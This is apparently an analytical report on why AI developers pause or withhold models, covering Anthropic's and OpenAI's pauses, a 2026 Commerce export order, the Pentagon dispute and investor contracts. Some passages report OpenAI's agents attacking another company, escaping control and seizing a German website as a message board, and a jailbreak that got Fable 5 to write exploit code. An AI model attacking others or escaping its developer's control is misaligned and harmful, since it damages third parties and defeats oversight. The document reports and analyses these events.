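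Anthropic is experimenting with a 14-day wait after training a model that improves on its predecessors before using it for research on future models, though safety work can begin as soon as the company approves the model for internal use. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days for much more capable models. Delaying research use is better evidence of concern about a model's own conduct than delaying its launch, because the developer gives up the research advantage that makes an unreleased model valuable.

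### Caution or self-protection?

A sceptic would point out that most of these pauses came when the companies were in trouble. OpenAI stopped training after its agents attacked another company, and again after a second escape. It announced the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. Prothom Alo reported in September that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and neither would want to do that while a runaway model was in the news. Anthropic announced its delay less than a week after the staff warnings appeared, and less than a month after an election in which many voters turned against AI.

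The companies' disclosures were also selective. According to a Reuters report cited by Prothom Alo, OpenAI kept quiet about another incident, in which its agents had taken over a German website and used it as a message board. Google made its admission only after a journalist asked. Companies that cared only about preventing harm would have had good reason to warn others early.

Still, the timing is weak evidence of insincerity. An attack by its own agents gives a developer new information about the danger as well as a legal problem, so a sincere developer would also pause just after one. In September, OpenAI also stopped its own staff from using its models, which no customer would notice, but this doesn't help show that it was sincere. If agents can damage other companies during an internal test, a developer that fears only lawsuits has to control internal use too.

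Kutuzov raises a more cynical possibility, that talk of models too dangerous to release builds public interest before a share offering. This explanation is plausible when a model is dangerous because it is very capable. It fits GPT-6.1 Astra poorly, because OpenAI said the model might do things it had no permission to do, and few customers would pay more for a model with that flaw.

The share-offering explanation doesn't fit the dates well in Anthropic's case either. The company completed its offering on 19 November, raising $81 billion, so a delay announced on the 30th can't have helped sell those shares. Announcing the delay before the sale, however, would have tested its convictions more. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* reports that they had fallen below the offering price in early trading six days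 earlier, so the rise may have been partly a recovery. Still, it gives no sign that investors punished the company for slowing down.

Anthropic also held back a model in 2022, before it faced any of these pressures. It finished training the first Claude that summer but decided not to release it, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* reports that Amodei wanted to avoid starting a race, and that the decision probably cost the company billions of dollars. Anthropic couldn't have known how much it was giving up, and the account comes largely from Amodei himself (TIME's co-owner also runs a company that has invested in Anthropic). But Anthropic then had about 50 employees, no planned share offering and no hacking scandal, so fear of lawsuits or regulators can't easily explain the choice.

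Amodei (2026) claims in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has given up revenue or much of its lead "at many points" to follow its mission. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says that those companies then become much more interested in adopting it. If so, a reputation for caution helps Anthropic recruit scarce researchers, which offsets some of what it loses by pausing. The blogger thezvi suspects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that some candidates may name a practice only because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. He accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing despite near-term losses, but says that at other times it doesn't.

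Amodei argues that AI companies should stay responsible for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have complied with new safety rules. This is some evidence against the view that he mainly fears liability, since a company that wanted protection from lawsuits would ask for the opposite. He also wants regulators to be able to block training and release across the industry, which would limit Anthropic's freedom but stop its competitors from overtaking it during a pause.

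It would be more telling if a developer let outsiders decide when a pause should end. Anthropic has promised independent evaluators the same access as its employees, and OpenAI has said it will too. These evaluators can inspect the companies' work, but the companies still decide when to resume. In thezvi's view, the evaluators also haven't received the full access they were promised, partly because the companies have intellectual property to hide.

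## Pressure from governments on national-security grounds

Anthropic and OpenAI chose when to pause and resume their work, but a government can take that choice away. Governments want developers to keep powerful models from foreigners and rivals, which can mean restricting access more than the developer would like. They also want to use the models on their own terms, which requires the developer to give up some control. In 2026 the US government pressed Anthropic to do both within four months.

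### When using a model counts as an export

American export law covers information as well as goods. Under the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department enforces, a company may need a licence to send certain technology abroad. It may also need one to share that technology with a foreign national in the United States who is not a permanent resident, because the law counts this as an export to that person's country. Lawyers call this a "deemed export". For example, if a company in San Francisco gives a controlled design to a French engineer on a work visa, the law treats it as an export to France.

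Export-control law fits weights fairly well, since anyone who can open the file has the technology itself. The Biden administration first placed weights under export control in January 2025, through the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule covered the closed weights of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold few if any models had then reached, and exempted published weights. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. The rule would have limited where developers could keep copies of their weights, but not their sales of hosted access, so it would mostly have required them to protect weights they already wanted to protect.

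Hosted access is much harder to fit into export law. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sends a prompt and receives an answer without seeing the model's weights or code. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which suggests that its members thought existing law didn't cover it.

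Commerce could respond that access to a model amounts to a slow transfer of the technology, because distillation lets a foreign company extract much of the model's ability from its answers. The Harvard essay compares this with ordinary software. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct a finished program's source code, but the regulations still exempt finished programs from the deemed-export rule. It is hard to see why distillation should make a conversation with a model a controlled release when the chance of a laborious reconstruction doesn't make a program one.

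In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) suggests a narrower theory, under which certain outputs, such as instructions needed to use a cyberweapon, could count as controlled technology. The government could then restrict those outputs, but it would need a further argument to ban foreigners from using the model at all.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. He forbade the company to give either model to any foreign national without a licence, including those in the United States and on its own staff. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were needed.

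Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets Commerce impose a licence requirement on one company immediately and without public consultation. The department had used such letters before to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Lutnick cited a regulation about military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia, but applied the ban to people of every foreign nationality. A customer with employees in Canada soon sued.

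Anthropic shut off both models for everyone within hours. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect at once and that Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Many users also reached the models indirectly. As Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) notes, a customer's internal software might pass on requests from foreign employees without anyone logging in to Claude. With more time, Anthropic could perhaps have built a service for verified Americans, but that evening it had to cut off Americans as well to obey the ban on foreigners.

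### How dangerous was the flaw?

The Commerce Department acted after Amazon reported a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Amazon invests in Anthropic and sells it computing power. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the vulnerability.

Rozenshtein summarises the administration's side as given by David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. Sacks said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and the company had refused. He said the flaw made a cyberweapon usable and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety.

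Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and the vulnerabilities minor. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it said the government had given it only verbal evidence. It later tested eight other models, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and said all of them could produce the code demonstration. If so, foreign attackers could still get elsewhere anything that cutting off Fable denied them, as Commey's study of substitutes would lead us to expect.

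Anthropic ran these tests itself, and it badly wanted its product back. Officials may also have worried more about what a better jailbreak would reveal than about the flaws in Amazon's report, since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* mentions an unconfirmed report that a group linked to China might have used the technique to reach Mythos. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export control at Commerce, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He also said that no other department had reviewed the letter or needed to. Outsiders can't judge the decision well without seeing the evaluation.

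Anthropic's wider objection was that nobody can yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak justified a recall, developers would have to stop releasing new frontier models. It still thought the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in a statute. Amodei had argued for such a power in an essay that month, before the letter arrived, and had also asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

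### How the models came back

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the list contained over 100 American companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 remained unavailable. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

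The United States lifted its export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. Anthropic had promised to look for security risks, report malicious use and work with officials on the release of future models. Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reports that the Commerce Department kept the right to require licences again if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

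Anthropic also added a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it increases interruptions to harmless programming work. The company hasn't published how much the episode cost, though its older models stayed on sale throughout.

The government ended the restrictions a week after the customer sued, before a court could settle whether hosted access is an export. Other developers therefore know that Commerce is willing to use this power, but not whether the power is lawful. A company that expects to win in court may still obey, because it can lose months of sales before the judgment.

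### A voluntary review with a threat behind it

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order on frontier models that relied on cooperation and created no mandatory licence. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs several departments to develop classified tests of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency decides which results make a model a "covered frontier model". The developer of such a model can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and can help officials choose those partners.

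A May draft of the order had allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). For a company four months ahead of its rivals, a full 30-day review uses up about a quarter of its lead, unless the rivals wait as well. The public may wait longer than 30 days, because the period ends when trusted partners get the model. But the company can still use the model internally during the review, and may need some of the time for its own tests.

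OpenAI faced similar pressure before the departments had finished the framework. On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI followed a request from officials and limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It called the limit a short-term step and opened the model to the public on 9 July. Axios reports that the company considered such reviews unsustainable, and Altman objected in particular to officials choosing its customers.

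His objection concerns fairness as well as delay. Testing a model lets officials find out whether it is dangerous, but approving a list of customers also lets them decide which businesses get a head start, and they can favour their friends. A government may have good reasons to put hospitals and power companies first, but it needs some public standard to convince the companies it leaves out that those were its reasons.

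Developers now have to consider what happens if they decline a voluntary review. Kessler told the House committee that companies know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the process in the order. A company's agreement to a review after June is therefore weak evidence that it wanted one. A company that cared only about profit might accept a 30-day delay to reduce the risk of losing a model after customers have come to depend on it.

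China has also restricted exports of AI technology. In 2020 it added recommendation algorithms like TikTok's to its export-control list, which gave it a say in any sale of the app. More recent press reports have described limits on overseas access to Chinese AI models, though their scope remains unclear. Such limits couldn't restrict access to the weights that DeepSeek and Moonshot have already published. But if a Chinese company stops publishing its best models, it may be following an instruction from Beijing, acting for the commercial reasons any successful developer has to keep its models closed, or both.

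### The Pentagon and its supplier

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic concerned who decides what a model may do once the customer has it. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to the company's account, summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Pentagon had been using Claude under a special usage policy but in September 2025 demanded the model for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal weapons that operate without human control.

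The Pentagon's position has some merit. An elected government, unlike a software supplier, answers to voters for its military decisions, and officials feared that soldiers could die if a model refused instructions during an operation. Amodei answered that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, and that the law hadn't caught up with the surveillance that AI makes possible. He thought the word "lawful" gave too little protection.

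Amodei said in February 2026 that the Pentagon had threatened to make Anthropic remove the limits by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production, and to label the company a supply-chain risk. He found the threats contradictory because the first implied that Claude was essential to national security and the second that it was a danger to it.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth chose the label on 3 March and notified Anthropic the next day. The label stopped military contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work, so it threatened Anthropic's sales to other companies as well as the contract. Anthropic's valuation in May suggests that investors didn't expect the label to ruin the company.

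### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged his use of each in a different court. In August a federal judge in California struck down the designation made under a defence-procurement law. That law covers the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a military system, and the judge found no such risk. The judge also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI.

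On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the second statute covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority decided that manipulation needn't be malicious, and that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's opinions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented and would have required malicious intent.

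Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the majority found Anthropic had sufficient control over Claude because it had trained the model and could in theory supply updates, even though the government had abandoned its claim that the company could alter the military's version after delivery. The judges also relied on evidence that Claude had refused some researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Every AI developer trains its models and decides what they should refuse, so the government could apply much of this reasoning to any of them.

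Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant the request, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The California ruling protects Anthropic from the designation under the first statute, but the Pentagon can still exclude the company's products under the second unless Anthropic wins a rehearing.

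### Taking away the off switch

Trump turned the Pentagon's demand into a general policy in a memorandum on 5 June. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs national-security agencies to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system on which their personnel depend. It also bars companies from materially modifying the system without the government's knowledge and approval.

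A developer that hosts its model can normally monitor it, repair it and cut off a user. An agency could accept a contract in which the company promises not to use these powers, but the company would still have them. To remove them, the agency would probably need a fixed copy of the model on machines that the company can't reach. Anthropic or OpenAI could still own the weights and forbid the agency to pass them on, but it could no longer monitor the model or cut off the user. Even a developer with no objection to military work might dislike this, because it couldn't quickly repair a fault it discovered after delivery.

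Agency heads must, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, including subcontractors. They can grant exceptions for up to a year. The memorandum also forbids unlawful surveillance, a narrower limit than the one Anthropic wanted, because lawful surveillance can still be very broad. Companies that cooperate receive benefits such as help with staff vetting, shared intelligence about threats and protection against distillation.

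Trump signed a memorandum meant to stop suppliers from switching off the government's AI. A week later, his commerce secretary caused Anthropic to switch off its two newest models. Officials had different aims in the two cases, but in both they wanted the final say over who could use a model.

### Why a developer might fear a takeover

No government has nationalised a leading AI company, but the possibility affects which lesser measures owners and founders will accept. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), Bostrom proposes that companies develop AGI under government safety rules and sell shares to people around the world, so that many countries benefit. One weakness of the plan is that the country where a company operates could seize the company, or leave it in private hands and take most of the gains through special taxes and rules.

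The American constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes. Investors can lose even then, because a government is likely to take only the companies that succeed. In an invented example, a company has a 20% chance of becoming worth $5 trillion and is otherwise worth nothing, so it is worth $1 trillion today. Now suppose that investors expect a 40% chance that the state will take a successful company and pay today's price of $1 trillion. The expected value falls to

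0.2 × (0.6 × $5 trillion + 0.4 × $1 trillion) = $680 billion

The prospect of a compensated takeover has reduced the company's value by 32%. If the state paid the full $5 trillion, investors would lose nothing, but a founder would still lose the right to decide. No market price includes what that right is worth to him. Someone who believes officials would misuse the model has another reason to object, which no payment would remove.

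Smaller interventions can do some of the same damage as a government takeover, without compensation. A state that picks a developer's customers, forbids limits on its own use of the models and can stop foreign sales controls much of what an owner normally controls, without owning a share. This gives the developer a reason to resist early demands before they become normal, but also a reason to grant modest ones, since a government that already gets what it wants has less need to take over.

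Some developers might prefer more state control. RAND found that protection against the best foreign hackers probably requires help from national-security agencies. A founder who trusts his government more than his competitors could also welcome a single national project, provided that the competitors had to join it.

### Patriotism, fear and the hope of contracts

A company may obey its government because it cares about the country, fears punishment or wants government business, and all three motives often lead to the same conduct. Patriotism belongs in χJ because it means caring about harm to the country even if the company wouldn't suffer. Fear of punishment, including the loss of existing contracts, belongs in P, and the profit from new contracts belongs in π.

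Events in June allow an unusually clear comparison between a government request and an order. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw Fable, and it refused. Bove cites a Politico report of requests to withdraw the model voluntarily. When Lutnick ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access and threatened penalties, it complied within hours, although it still thought the danger was small. Patriotism and the hope of contracts were already reasons to grant the request. The order added legal force, so fear of penalties or respect for the law best explains the change.

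The comparison is imperfect because the request and the order were for different things, and the administration is the main source for the request. A patriotic company could also have believed that withdrawing the model would hurt American defenders more than foreign attackers. Still, the comparison is better evidence of the company's motives than anything Anthropic or the government said about them.

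The hope of getting contracts does not explain Anthropic's conduct toward the Pentagon well, because Anthropic already had a contract and refused the changes the Pentagon told it to make. Its conduct is also evidence that fear was not its only motive, since it kept its two limits after officials threatened it. OpenAI's restraint with GPT-5.6 is harder to interpret. It limited the release after only a request, but it had seen Anthropic lose two models a fortnight earlier, so the decision is weaker evidence of goodwill than the same decision would have been in May.

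Help that a company gives before anyone threatens it is better evidence of its motives. Anthropic says it had worked with the government on testing for nearly two years before the June order. But testing costs little and brings useful expertise and contacts. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to companies with majority Chinese ownership, which no law required. An executive told the Financial Times that this would cost it revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Patriotism explains that decision better than fear, though the decision also made distillation harder for Chinese competitors.

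We would learn more by removing one motive at a time. If a court ruled that the Commerce Department can't control hosted access, a company that had cooperated out of fear would stop offering officials early use of its models, while a patriotic one would continue. A company that had hoped for contracts would lose interest in helping if the government barred it from all federal work.

Anthropic partly met that second test. At the end of June, while the Pentagon was trying to exclude it, the company promised other officials early access to models, staff for joint research and a share of its computing power. But it could still sell to civilian agencies, it wanted Fable back, and Bove points out that open hostility from the administration could have obstructed its planned share offering. The same help would be stronger evidence of conviction if Anthropic offered it with no share sale ahead and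 no model to recover, especially if the courts had also limited Commerce's power to switch off its models.

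## Contracts, charters and laws that bind the developer

The Commerce Department imposed its June order without Anthropic's consent, but developers accepted many of their other obligations voluntarily, usually in return for something such as an investor's money or the public's trust. Years later, these promises may prevent a developer from sharing a model it wants to share, or require it to share one it would rather keep.

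### When an obligation binds

Suppose a developer would gain G by breaking an obligation. Let p be the chance that somebody with the right to enforce the obligation does so successfully, and F what the developer then loses. R is what it loses even if nobody goes to court, such as customers' trust or employees who resign. The developer keeps the obligation if

pF + R > G

It can also ask for permission. If whoever holds the right would give it up for a price W, the developer will choose the cheaper of the two ways out, so the obligation holds only if

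min(pF + R, W) > G

In a hypothetical example, a developer has promised to sell its models only through one cloud company but could earn $1 billion by also selling through a second. Breaking the contract would carry a 30% chance of paying $5 billion in damages, an expected cost of $1.5 billion, so the developer keeps its promise. But if the second sales channel would cost the first cloud company only $300 million, that company should be willing to waive the promise for $500 million. Both companies would then gain, and the developer could use the second channel without breaching the contract.

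How firmly an obligation binds a developer therefore depends heavily on who can waive it. A business partner will usually do so for enough money. An attorney general can't openly sell consent, though a successor may have different priorities. A company that has only announced a policy can drop it without anyone's consent, at some risk to its reputation.

In the terms used earlier, pF is part of the expected penalties P, and lost customers are counted under profit. The condition leaves out people who keep their word because they think it is right. If a developer keeps a costly promise that nobody could enforce and that few people would notice if it broke, that is good evidence of conviction.

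### What OpenAI owed Microsoft

Microsoft has put more than $13 billion into OpenAI since 2019, according to Fortune (2025), and received rights to OpenAI's technology in return. The contracts are mostly secret, but the companies have published summaries of two revisions, one on 28 October 2025 (Microsoft, 2025) and another on 27 April 2026 (Microsoft, 2026).

| Clause | October 2025 | April 2026 |
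|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, no longer exclusive |
| Where OpenAI may sell | API products only on Microsoft's cloud, Azure, until AGI, except to US national-security customers; other products on any cloud | All products on any cloud, though normally on Azure first |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue until a panel verifies AGI | The same percentage through 2030, up to a total cap |
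| Microsoft's rights to research methods | Until a panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | No change announced |

The October licence required OpenAI to share its models with Microsoft and to keep them from Microsoft's competitors. Microsoft's rights covered the weights, the design of the models and the code for running them. Its research rights also included models that OpenAI intended only for internal use. Microsoft may therefore still have had rights to a model that OpenAI withheld from the public, although the summary doesn't specify when OpenAI had to hand anything over.

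For reasons unrelated to safety, OpenAI couldn't sell API access to its main models through Amazon or Google. Companies that usually bought cloud services from either one couldn't get the models there.

The October revision also allowed OpenAI to release open-weight models that met "requisite capability criteria", which the companies didn't publish. This suggests that the contract had previously limited such releases, though OpenAI had already published its gpt-oss models that year. Microsoft agreed that if it used OpenAI's technology to build its own AGI before anyone had declared AGI, its models would stay under a limit on computing power.

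Microsoft's exclusivity lasted only six months after that. Directions on Microsoft (2026) reports that Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, which planned to buy two gigawatts of computing capacity on Amazon's own chips. Microsoft hinted at a dispute but did not sue, and in April it gave up its exclusive rights.

Microsoft had good reasons to settle. In October it owned about 27% of OpenAI, worth roughly $135 billion. If a lawsuit had reduced OpenAI's value by 5%, Microsoft's stake would have lost about $6.75 billion, so OpenAI could reasonably expect it not to sue. In return for its consent, Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft no longer depended on whether anyone declared AGI.

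### The clause about artificial general intelligence

A clause in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, its largest investor, would have let OpenAI withhold AGI from Microsoft, which would have lost its commercial rights once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the clause to 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft.

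The companies then had to decide what counted as AGI. OpenAI's charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, a definition that would be hard for a court to apply. Willison cites a December 2024 report by The Information that a 2023 agreement between the companies used a financial test. OpenAI would have AGI when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Under that test, the clause that seemed to keep AGI from investors would have taken effect only once OpenAI could pay its earliest investors in full.

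Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI. By declaring AGI, it could in effect release itself from its contract with Microsoft, at the risk of a lawsuit over whether it had acted honestly. Fortune reports that people saw this as leverage over Microsoft, which was reportedly worried that OpenAI might declare AGI too early.

The October revision took away that power by requiring an independent panel of experts to verify the declaration. It also extended Microsoft's model rights to systems built after AGI, with "appropriate safety guardrails". A declaration could still have ended Microsoft's exclusivity and its share of OpenAI's revenue, but Microsoft would have kept its rights to the models.

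In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft said their definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved were unchanged. In April they agreed that OpenAI would pay Microsoft through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and Directions on Microsoft both conclude that the AGI clause is gone. It may still apply to Microsoft's rights to research methods, which the April announcement didn't mention.

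OpenAI gave up its best contractual right to withhold an AGI from Microsoft, and in return could restructure its business and sell through any cloud provider. This is weak evidence that its leaders valued control of AGI less than money and commercial freedom, since they may have thought that the right would fail in court or that the $100 billion test made it useless.

### Computing bills

Contracts for computing power make it more expensive to withhold a model. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. It hasn't published the schedule, but payments spread evenly over ten years would come to $25 billion a year. At that rate, OpenAI would owe $12.5 billion over six months even if it withheld its best model, unless the contract let it postpone the payments.

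A fixed computing bill also makes withholding a model more expensive. Suppose a model would bring in $500 million a month and need $300 million of computing a month to serve its customers. A developer that pays only for the computing it uses would give up $200 million a month by withholding the model, while one that has already committed to paying for the computers would give up the full $500 million, unless it had another good use for them.

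These contracts don't require OpenAI to sell access, since it could use the machines for research. But it has to get the money to pay for them from customers or investors, and investors put money in because they expect customers later. A developer that bought its computers to stay ahead may therefore feel pressure to release a model earlier than its safety staff would like.

### OpenAI's notice to Cursor

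A contract can also make it easy to refuse a customer. On 28 August 2026 OpenAI told SpaceX that it would stop supplying models to Cursor, a popular program for writing code with AI. Shah and Kalia report for Reuters that SpaceX had agreed in June to buy Cursor's maker for $60 billion in shares and completed the purchase earlier in August.

OpenAI's contract with Cursor gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI proposed to end Cursor's access on 12 November, the latest date the contract allowed, and said it would not supply future models in the meantime. That ruled out GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI was about to release.

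OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms. It accused Twitter, which SpaceX now owns, of breaking a contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought the site. It also said Musk had admitted under oath that his AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX too, had violated OpenAI's terms of service. Those are real reasons for distrust, but OpenAI also had other reasons to leave. It was in a long feud with Musk, and IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argues that the decision strengthens Codex, OpenAI's own coding product.

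A decision like this one can be explained without the feud or a history of broken contracts. In June 2025 Anthropic cut back the coding company Windsurf's access to Claude after reports that OpenAI was about to buy it, because Anthropic didn't want to supply a competitor. IDC notes that developers can keep using supported OpenAI models in Cursor if they have their own OpenAI accounts. This lets OpenAI monitor each developer and cut off anyone who breaks its terms, which addresses its stated concern. It also gives OpenAI a direct relationship with Cursor's customers.

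The contract explains the timing of OpenAI's decision better than the motive. If OpenAI had waited to see how SpaceX behaved, it might have lost its right to cancel and had to keep supplying a rival. A right to cancel that expires can push even an undecided developer to withdraw access.

### OpenAI's charter and two attorneys general

In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce how much research it published. It also promised to stop competing with any careful project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. OpenAI itself judges whether a project is careful or close enough, so a rival could hardly hold it to that promise.

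The nonprofit that controls OpenAI has much stronger obligations, because state officials supervise charities. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

OpenAI had planned to remove the nonprofit from control of the business. After pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, it instead turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose, and left the nonprofit in control. The attorneys general agreed not to object on several conditions:

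- The nonprofit's board appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chairman, initially the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can't sit on the company's board but may attend its meetings.

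OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) resembles a contract. A court in San Francisco settles disputes over it. It ends only if both sides agree in writing, so OpenAI can't drop it alone, the way it could drop a policy on its website.

However, the agreement is less restrictive than it may appear, because the committee can halt a release but has no duty to do so. If the committee approved a dangerous model, an attorney general would probably have to prove that directors had failed in their duties or considered profits when they shouldn't have, which is much harder than proving that the committee didn't exist. The agreement doesn't set a fine, so F would mostly consist of a court order and the trouble of fighting it.

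The nonprofit also keeps control only while it holds a special class of shares, which its board may decide to give up. The nonprofit must notify California's attorney general at least 21 days before consenting to a change of control. The attorney general can't veto the change under this clause, but would have time to go to court.

A critic named Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. That overlooks the board's dismissal of Altman in November 2023. His doubt that the board would do something similar again is more reasonable, because many of the same people could sit on the boards of both the nonprofit and the business. OpenAI had a year to ensure that at least two of the nonprofit's directors were not also on the business's board.

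The attorneys general have shown some willingness to enforce the conditions. Not For Private Gain, a campaign group that opposed OpenAI's original plan, quotes Delaware's Kathy Jennings as saying her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom". Senior OpenAI staff must also be available to meet California's officials every quarter. But the attorneys general's jurisdiction is over OpenAI, and the committee oversees only OpenAI and the companies it controls, which don't include Microsoft. The published terms don't make clear whether a decision to halt a release would stop Microsoft from using its own rights to the model.

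### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but it was never a charity, so no attorney general supervises its mission in this way. Delaware law requires its directors to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and the company's stated public benefit. Only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, and in a private company they need at least 2% of the shares, which would have cost over $19 billion at Anthropic's May valuation of $965 billion. In a company listed on a national exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough.

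Anthropic's share offering in November made it much easier for a shareholder to sue, but such a suit would still be hard to win. The law requires the directors to balance several interests and gives them wide discretion in doing so. The company's legal form mainly protects directors who give up profit for the mission and does little to compel them to do so.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has more direct influence. As Anthropic described it in 2023, the trust's members had no financial stake in the company and were to choose a growing share of the board, eventually a majority. They could therefore replace directors who ignored the mission, but a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without its consent.

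In April 2026 Anthropic also gave the trustees the power to request an outside review of a safety report and to approve the reviewers. But they can't veto changes to the safety policy itself, which the chief executive and another official propose and the board approves after consulting the trust.

### What Anthropic removed from its promise to pause

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary plan for handling catastrophic risks, in September 2023. PC Gamer quotes the original promise to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety measures fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company's safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

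The first two versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) allowed exceptions, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The first let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless competitor was close to causing a global catastrophe. The second let it lower its safeguards whenever a competitor was about to reach a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protections.

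Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the general promise. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It now promises to delay development or release in only two situations, both involving models that could roughly double the pace of AI progress:

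- Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
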